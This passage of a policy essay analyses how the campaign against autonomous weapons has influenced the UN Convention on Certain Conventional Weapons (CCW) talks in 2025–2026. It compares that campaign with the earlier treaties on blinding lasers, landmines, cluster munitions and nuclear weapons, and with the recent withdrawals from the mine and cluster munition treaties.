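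The coalition made the same compromise in August 2026, when it supported a text without the ban and planned to seek the ban once negotiations began. Demanding the ban at the outset would probably have driven away some governments that were willing to start from the chair's draft. But the compromise meant that a government could support the campaign's immediate goal while opposing what Stop Killer Robots calls the "critical ethical and legal issue". Jurist reported that, after the November conference, the coalition complained that the new mandate would delay prohibitions on anti-personnel systems.

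### Words and draft clauses

The best evidence of the campaign's influence is the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013 and governments later used. Belgium and many other states asked for it in the Geneva text, and the ICRC was still using it in November 2026. Lord Astor had already promised human control, so Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and the question of what a minister's promise would have to include for the control to count as meaningful.

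The experts dropped the phrase "meaningful human control" from their text. In August the coalition Stop Killer Robots had warned that the talks were so focused on compliance with existing law that the broader importance of such control might be "downplayed". Campaigners had partly encouraged that focus by arguing that the weapons threatened the law of war, which allowed governments to answer that the law was enough.

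Human Rights Watch may have influenced one clause. The requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable returned to the draft after the organisation asked for it. The timing doesn't prove influence, since governments may have made the same request in private. The change lasted only until the September session, when American and Russian objections outweighed the preferences of any observer.

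Open advocacy can also make a text harder to agree on. The coalition's request in March 2026 to let a list of good practices become binding may have had this effect. Campaigners who want a voluntary text to become law later do better if opponents don't notice that aim, and a public campaign can hardly hide it.

### Keeping count of governments

Much of the campaign's work consists of recording which governments have said what. Its research arm, Automated Decision Research, keeps a public list of state positions and counted 130 states that had expressed general support for a binding instrument by September 2026. A second count covers states willing to negotiate from the Geneva text, and it grew as follows:

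- September 2025: Brazil read out the joint statement of 42 countries. With a working paper that 44 states submitted to the parties' meeting in November, the total for the year came to 46.
- March 2026: 41 countries expressed support, either alone or through a group, and 26 of them had not done so before. The African Group of parties to the Convention made one of the group statements.
- September 2026: Brazil presented a new version of its statement with 47 supporters, four of them new to the count.

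That made 76 states, 70 of them parties to the Convention. For the first time, campaigners could show that a majority of the Convention's 128 parties had accepted a specific draft as a starting point. This is much more useful when arguing with diplomats than general support for a treaty, because a government can favour a treaty for years without accepting any particular text.

Automated Decision Research notes, however, that some of the 76 states have not explicitly supported a legal instrument. Some may have been counted only through a regional group, which is a weaker commitment than a statement of their own. The states also supported versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the last session. The count was last updated on 4 September, hours before the experts adopted a shorter report, so it is not evidence that 76 governments wanted to negotiate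 from that report. Human Rights Watch nevertheless cited the count soon afterwards while arguing that the final text was good enough.

The growth of the list also does not show what caused it. Brazil organised the joint statements, and the African Group spoke on its own behalf. It is reasonable to think campaigners helped, because they had urged governments to take this step and a public list makes it easier for a government to see that it would not be alone. But diplomacy between states, or alarm at the use of drones in Ukraine, could have produced the same growth.

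The researchers also counted how often each government spoke, and those results are less encouraging. At the March session, 49 countries contributed. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times, and another 21 countries spoke at least five times. Thirteen of these 26 countries supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. Russia and the United States were reported opponents of a treaty, and European diplomats later listed South Korea among the states resisting binding rules.

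### Naming a government that stays silent

A public record lets campaigners criticise a government by name. In 2025 Article 36 wrote in a headline that the UK "stays mute" while France, Germany and 40 others agreed. The comparison was well chosen because British ministers could not easily dismiss France and Germany, both major military allies, as naive about defence.

In November 2026 Britain, which had previously been silent, reportedly supported negotiating an instrument whose legal status was undecided. This was some movement, but the position suited a government that wanted to keep its options open, and nothing in the public record connects it with Article 36's criticism.

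The British government's refusal in 2024 to define autonomous weapons offers more direct evidence of the campaign's influence. The government refused partly because it feared how campaigners would use a definition. The campaign thus changed what ministers were willing to write down, but this left British policy less clear, when Article 36 had been asking for more clarity.

Parliamentary pressure has produced statements more often than rules. The Commons debate of June 2013 led Alistair Burt to give an "absolute guarantee", which campaigners could quote against later ministers, and Belgium's parliament passed its resolution in 2018, but neither created a law. Still, ministers' answers in the official record are useful to anyone who wants to show that policy has shifted, and most of what the public knows about the British shift comes from them.

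### Beyond the diplomats

The campaign also tries to reach people outside foreign ministries. Stop Killer Robots runs a petition, a youth network and an art contest, helps supporters approach politicians, and has separate material for workers in technology companies. It is hard to see what effect this has had on the talks, though it may have had some.

Technology workers may have an advantage over other supporters, because armed forces need their employers' products. But companies can easily reverse the limits they accept, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon resembles a campaign demand, but campaigners who think no machine should choose to kill a person cannot count on the company's support once its models improve.

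Religious and humanitarian organisations bring a different kind of authority to the campaign. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, which represents a Christian body with a long pacifist tradition, has criticised the Convention's procedure rather than the weapons. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes an article in which she argues that consensus has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement", and that this gives disproportionate leverage to anyone willing to withhold agreement. In a radio interview just before the November conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and other governments to prepare talks elsewhere. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for binding rules the day before. None of these appeals moved Russia, but their more likely audience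 was governments that already wanted a treaty.

In August, Stop Killer Robots wrote that "public alarm is growing", without citing a survey. A survey could test this, but the result would depend heavily on the question. People asked about machines that hunt human beings may well answer differently from people asked about a drone that finishes an attack on a tank after the enemy jams its radio. Most would probably support "human control" in general, as almost every government does. A poll would be useful in the Geneva dispute only if pollsters asked which weapons people would give up to keep human control, and whether they would still give them up if an enemy did not.

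### Reporting on the talks

Small delegations, journalists and the public rely on campaigners for much of what they know about the negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) summarised the session at which the 42 states made their declaration, and the organisation publishes longer reports on individual meetings. Automated Decision Research used its archive of statements to count who had spoken. When negotiators weakened the mandate behind closed doors in November 2026, Løvold published the successive drafts within hours.

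These writers also want a treaty, and the September 2025 summary told states to take their commitment seriously and start negotiating a binding instrument as soon as possible. A notice of Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes the delegations as stressing the "urgent need for strong international rules", though several of the delegations that spoke most at that session opposed a treaty. The reports are still valuable because they name speakers and link to documents readers can check. The United Nations' automatic transcripts now provide a second record of the formal meetings, but nobody transcribes the informal ones.

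### When observers have to leave

Observers at the Convention include states that have not joined it, international organisations and civil society groups. They can submit papers and can usually speak in formal meetings, but they take no part in decisions. Their influence depends on whether they hear governments' objections in time to answer them.

The expert group often consulted governments and observers separately. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, called an online consultation on 28 May 2025 a "welcome change" because both attended together. Earlier consultations under the same mandate had kept them apart, and the group planned three more separate ones. In January 2026, the chair again met observers on their own and explained his latest changes to the text (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Campaigners can comment on a draft in a separate meeting, but they cannot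 hear which government objects to a clause or answer its reasons.

The decisive talks in September 2026 took place in private. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair ended the last formal meeting by asking the "High Contracting Parties" to reconvene in another room at 7.30 p.m. to finalise and adopt the report. Press accounts say that observers were not present. Governments also lost the chance to speak publicly at the adoption. Türkiye had planned to deliver its statement on the report's legal status then, but its delegate said that this would not be possible and read it out beforehand. Campaigners learned of the deletions too late to offer alternatives or to ask friendly delegations why they were accepting them.

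Two annual meetings under the Convention's existing protocols on mines and on explosive remnants of war ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting their agendas, in a dispute over observers. Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Under its terms, the whole segment would have to stop if any state complained of a breach.

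Russia's conditions were aimed at the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Campaigners would also have lost their place in the debate. Løvold reports that Ireland objected that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and that Britain said making observers speak last would suggest they had nothing to contribute. Germany argued that one delegation would be taking over the president's powers. The United States, which shared Russia's opposition to a treaty, also objected to the conditions. When the review conference opened three days later, Russia blocked its agenda too, and the talks continued informally without observers.

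Russia reasonably objected that the European Union's speeches about Ukraine did little to settle the rules on mines. But Russia's remedy would have let a single complaint silence the ICRC or a mine survivors' group for something another speaker had said. A better argument for closing some meetings is that diplomats make concessions more easily when nobody will quote them. In November this worked against the campaign, because most of the governments making concessions wanted a treaty.

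Opening the talks to observers probably would not have changed the final word from "elaborate" back to "negotiate". Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations, and campaigners in the room could not have changed that. Observers might have had more effect on Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which would have had to soften their positions in front of their own supporters. It is hard to say whether that would have produced a better mandate or none at all. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* includes the campaign's demand for "full participation of civil society and other observers" in any negotiations. Russia could also refuse this demand under the Convention's consensus practice.

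### A function instead of an object

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2021 that the methods of the campaign against landmines are poorly suited to autonomous weapons, because autonomy is a function, not an object. Campaigners can photograph a landmine and armies can destroy it, but autonomy in a drone may be only a software setting. The name "killer robots" is memorable, but it suggests a machine that nobody has built, which makes it easier for a minister to say that his country has none.

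The campaign's programme partly answers this objection. It combines prohibitions with rules on how people use the weapons that remain legal, so it no longer depends on banning a category of machine. The proposed ban on anti-personnel systems does single out one group of weapons, but it defines them by what they target and is simple enough to explain to a soldier or a voter. Violations would still be difficult to prove.

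Critics also argue that autonomous weapons are too small a part of the problem. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes that governments long discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons and began to give the wider subject more attention in 2023 (SIPRI). SIPRI (2025) warns that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions. Software that proposes targets for a person to approve could affect far more strikes than weapons that act alone, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would mostly not apply to it.

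In August Stop Killer Robots argued that a treaty was urgent, citing reports that linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. It distinguished these cases from the autonomous weapons it said were being deployed in Ukraine, but the treaty it sought would not have applied to a strike a human had approved. Campaigners can fairly reply that a treaty on autonomous weapons already has a draft text and majority support, which a treaty that also covered decision-support software lacks. Adding that software to the Geneva talks would also give opponents many more clauses to dispute.

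Defence officials make the more basic objection that the campaign treats less human involvement as a danger in itself, when the important question is whether force does what the commander intends. In September 2026, Türkiye added an industrial concern, asking that the experts' report not restrict legitimate research or require states to share source code and training data.

This criticism is fair when applied to some campaign slogans, but less so when applied to the campaign's lawyers. The coalition has accepted that missile defences such as Phalanx seem to be under adequate control. The remaining disagreement is about weapons that search for people, or that search a wide area for a long time. Officials who defend autonomy with the example of a ship under missile attack have not yet answered the campaign's objections to those weapons.

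## Earlier weapons treaties and the option of leaving the consensus forum

Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons can keep negotiating inside the Convention, where any state can block an agreement, or write a treaty elsewhere with whoever will join. Governments used the first route to ban blinding lasers in 1995, and the second to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In 2017 a majority of the world's governments adopted a ban on nuclear weapons without any of the states that own them.

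### Blinding lasers

Before 1995 governments had promised very little about blinding lasers. Sweden and the ICRC had argued since the 1980s that such weapons broke the old rule against causing soldiers needless suffering. The United States disagreed, and its forces were developing portable lasers that could blind. A Chinese company was already advertising one for export.

The deadlock ended when the United States changed its position. Human Rights Watch had publicised the American programmes, and members of Congress had objected. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Six weeks later the parties to the Convention adopted a protocol that used the same test, so the test in a national policy became part of a treaty.

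The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted the protocol, though the United States took until 2009. No army appears to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since. The protocol's effect is hard to judge because armies gave up so little. They can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that those lasers cause incidentally. Few units had blinding lasers in 1995, whereas many armed forces already own autonomous weapons.

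The Convention has not banned any new type of weapon since 1995, but campaigners sometimes overstate this. Paul Hannon, commenting on Løvold's account of the November 2026 conference, wrote that it had "achieved nothing of substance since 1995". In fact, the parties tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and extended the Convention to civil wars in 2001. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which requires states to help clear the unexploded shells and bombs that fighting leaves behind, though many of its duties apply only where a state finds them feasible.

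### Anti-personnel mines

By the mid-1990s several governments had restricted their own mines. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, in 1994 President Bill Clinton called for their eventual elimination, and Belgium banned them by law in 1995. But when the parties to the Convention revised their mines protocol in May 1996, the states that relied on mines would accept only modest limits.

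Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, broke the deadlock that October. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa and closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a ban. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when the others refused. Under a consensus rule, the other states would have had to grant the exception or go without a treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

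The treaty had 166 parties at its peak, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. But Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have some mines left. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another party, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies.

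### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode and then act much like mines. Belgium banned these weapons in 2006, but most governments promised only to follow existing law. That summer Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon. In November the Convention's review conference agreed only to further expert talks, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 of them promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Governments adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

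Several states wanted exemptions for their own models of munition. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls challenging them to show conclusively that any of these was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians. But Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, found that about 10% of bomblets failed to explode on impact and that 25% of those with self-destruct devices did not work as intended.

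The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or deactivate it. Armies use shells of this type against tanks. The governments most worried about indiscriminate weapons therefore considered a munition that finds its own target the safer choice. Negotiators of a new treaty would have to explain when that is still true.

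The convention now has 112 parties, according to Mines Action Canada. Britain, France and Germany joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel again did not. Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia also stayed out. The parties have destroyed over a million stockpiled cluster munitions, by the ICRC's count. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since 2008.

The United States and others later proposed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions inside the Convention. About 50 states blocked it in 2011 because it would have given legal cover to weapons that many of them had just banned. Supporters of strict rules can also use the veto, and they use it more confidently when they already have their own treaty.

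### Nuclear weapons

In the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. France and China took on the same duty when they joined in 1992. The arsenals shrank after the Cold War, but by 2016 nobody was negotiating their abolition.

Frustrated governments turned to the General Assembly, which voted in December 2016 by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. No state had a veto at the conference, which adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one.

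More than 70 states have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no NATO member and none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has. Most of those that joined had already renounced nuclear weapons under other treaties, so they had little to change. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states continued to resist disarmament commitments and increased spending on their arsenals. Supporters of the ban expected its stigma to work over decades, and they may be right, but there is little evidence of an effect so far.

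The nuclear ban has changed much less than the mine and cluster munition treaties, probably because almost none of the states that joined it had nuclear weapons to give up. Britain, France and Germany gave up mines and cluster munitions they owned when they joined the other two treaties. The absence of the most heavily armed states cannot explain the difference, because they are missing from all three.

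### How states outside the treaties behave

Until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the evidence from states that never joined looked encouraging. An older Amnesty International USA statement said that 41 of the more than 50 countries that had made mines had stopped, and that the only government forces to lay them in the previous five years were those of Syria, Myanmar and North Korea. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped producing cluster munitions and that only ten countries, all outside the convention, have used them since it came into being.

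The United States could have used mines freely. It stopped exporting them five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot explain that decision. But it also made none after 1997 and used only one, in Afghanistan in 2002, even though its policy kept changing. According to the Stimson Center, some administrations confined mines to the Korean Peninsula, while Donald Trump's first administration let commanders use self-destructing models anywhere. American forces probably held back partly because they were mostly fighting insurgents among civilians and had little need of minefields, but the political damage from using a weapon that most allies had banned must have counted too.

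The restraint has weakened since 2022. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, and Landmine Monitor reports that Myanmar's forces are increasingly using them and that Iran and North Korea use them along their borders. It lists twelve states outside the treaty that make mines or have not ruled out making them, of which India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making them now. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

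Trade in cluster munitions has revived as well. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch. Handicap International (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, and that North Korean cluster munitions appeared in Ukraine that year. DanChurchAid lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed users in 2025 and the first half of 2026.

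One piece of evidence points the other way. In March 2026, anti-tank mines of an American type turned up in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that air-dropped dispensers often hold anti-personnel mines as well, but that the pictures showed no sign of any. A handful of pictures cannot establish whether American crews left them out on purpose, but if they did, the stigma against anti-personnel mines had persisted even though the Pentagon had begun lifting its restrictions three months earlier.

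On this record, a treaty can discourage states that have not joined it from using a weapon they do not badly need. It has much less effect once those states are fighting a large war or arming someone who is. Several states that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons think they badly need such weapons.

### The withdrawals since 2025

According to the ICRC, no state had denounced a global humanitarian treaty before 2025. Five have now done so, one of them twice. The dates come from Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), and Global Rift.

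| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | Early 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to start making mines. Norway borders Russia too and has stayed in both treaties, so the threat did not force the five to leave. But Norway's border is short and in the far north, and its government can more easily do without minefields.

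All five states left lawfully. They gave six months' notice, and Finland's parliament had to vote first. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's departure from the cluster munition treaty. The remaining parties to the mine treaty expressed "regret" over the exits from it. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered that wording too weak. By late 2026, after Lebanon had joined, the mine treaty had 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

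American policy changed much faster. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum reversing the Biden administration's limits on anti-personnel mines and asking for a new policy within 90 days, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. He did not need to notify other governments or wait for a vote. A government that leaves a treaty has to announce its decision, defend it and wait, which gives opponents at home and abroad some time to argue.

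Ukraine could not leave that way because the mine treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is engaged in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, so they consider Ukraine still bound. Landmine Monitor nonetheless found increasing indications that Ukrainian forces were using mines, though it could not determine the scale. Ukraine's foreign ministry complains that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The complaint is difficult to answer because Ukraine joined the treaty in peacetime and is fighting a state that never joined.

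No state left the mine treaty for about a quarter of a century, through many changes of government. Then five withdrew when they began to take the prospect of invasion seriously. The drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could require a longer notice period, perhaps two years, but the states nearest to Russia would then be less likely to join.

### Where software differs from a mine

The mine treaty already regulates a function, so Rosert and Sauer's objection to the mine comparison, that autonomy is a function and not an object, is only partly right. The treaty bans mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not those that a soldier sets off. A Claymore, a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier fires it by wire but not if someone rigs it to a tripwire. For this one kind of weapon, 162 states have accepted that a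 human must decide to fire at a person, although the treaty never mentions human control. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses the same three triggers.

The comparison with the mine ban fails because a treaty on autonomous attacks would not require states to give up the weapons themselves. A country that has destroyed its mines must build new ones before it can use them, which takes time and is hard to hide, whereas one that renounced autonomous attacks would keep its drones. If war threatened, it could give notice of withdrawal, prepare the software during the notice period and switch the fleet over on the day its withdrawal took effect. This makes such a treaty easier to join than the mine ban was, but less reassuring to neighbouring states. There would be no equivalent of the 55 million destroyed mines to count, and outsiders would struggle to check the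 software.

Mines also have no civilian use, so governments could ban their production and trade without affecting other industries. But farmers, film crews and delivery companies buy much the same cameras, processors and recognition software as the makers of radar-hunting drones, so a treaty would have to regulate finished weapons and military software rather than the components.

The protocol on blinding lasers is a partial model. It bans only lasers designed to blind and leaves rangefinders in service. But a purpose that is obvious in a piece of hardware may not be visible in a drone that can do several things, and a manufacturer could call its autonomous mode a backup. A ban based on capability, the Geneva experts' test, could cover drones whose crews never switch the mode on. A rule on use, such as "do not let the weapon select a person as its target", avoids both problems and would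 probably be the most durable part of a treaty.

### What a treaty without the largest powers could do

Suppose eighty or ninety states, including Germany and Brazil, agreed to ban autonomous attacks on people and to limit how long and how far other autonomous weapons may search, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out.

A defence minister in a member state could no longer satisfy the commitment by redefining "autonomous", because the treaty would define the term. Members would probably have to pass criminal laws, as Britain did for cluster munitions. If Germany joined and the treaty also banned transfers, a German company could not sell a drone that hunts people to anyone, including a non-member. American makers would lose customers too. In 2016 the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions ended production after orders fell and political objections made export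 approvals difficult, although the United States had never joined the convention banning them.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would need special rules for alliances. The cluster munition treaty lets its members fight alongside states that have not joined, as long as the members do not use the weapons themselves or ask for them when the choice of munitions is entirely theirs. NATO countries would surely insist on a similar clause. Such a clause would make it possible for an American ally to join, but it would also let a German officer take part in an operation in which American drones selected their own targets.

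The treaty would not stop Russia from using autonomous drones, nor would it bind the United States. It might help form a customary rule, though the powers that stayed out could slow this process or exempt themselves as persistent objectors. Members facing Russia would also give up a capability that Russia keeps, but they would give up less under a ban limited to attacks on people than under one that also covered drones that target vehicles.

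The United States pushed for its own, weaker protocol on cluster munitions inside the Convention for three years after the Dublin treaty, so the outside treaty seems to have increased its interest in a deal. This is evidence against another argument for the consensus rule, which is that a breakaway treaty gives the main producers an excuse to stop negotiating because others have made separate arrangements.

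### Who might lead

No government appears to have announced by early December 2026 that it will host or lead talks outside the Convention. Løvold wrote after the November conference that states serious about rules would have to pursue them "elsewhere", but named none that had committed to doing so. The most obvious candidates are the seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that proposed a one-year negotiation. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) explains that they planned to negotiate a protocol to the Convention. The 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 also spoke of doing so "within the CCW", as quoted by Automated Decision Research. None of these states can therefore be counted as supporters of a separate treaty.

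Two weeks of silence does not mean much, since Canada waited about five months after the disappointing mines protocol of 1996 before issuing its invitation. Norway, however, acted almost at once in 2006, even though the Convention's parties had just agreed to keep talking. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028, and some may sincerely want to see what the experts produce.

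A government that decided to act could choose between two procedures. It could hold its own conference, as Canada and Norway did, and invite only states that accept the goal, which makes a strict text more likely. Or it could ask the General Assembly to convene one, as the supporters of the nuclear ban did. Every state could then attend and seek exceptions, but none could veto the result. The 163 states that voted for the October 2026 resolution did not promise to support either course, because the resolution asked the Convention's own parties to negotiate.

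The number of willing states is unlikely to be the obstacle. The mine process began with 50 states and the cluster munition process with 46, while campaigners had already counted 76 that would negotiate from a draft on autonomous weapons. Which states take part matters more. France and Germany reportedly did not insist on a binding text in November. If they and Britain joined a separate treaty, it could change what well-equipped armies buy, as the mine and cluster munition treaties did. Without them, it would probably have less effect on what those armies buy, like the nuclear ban.
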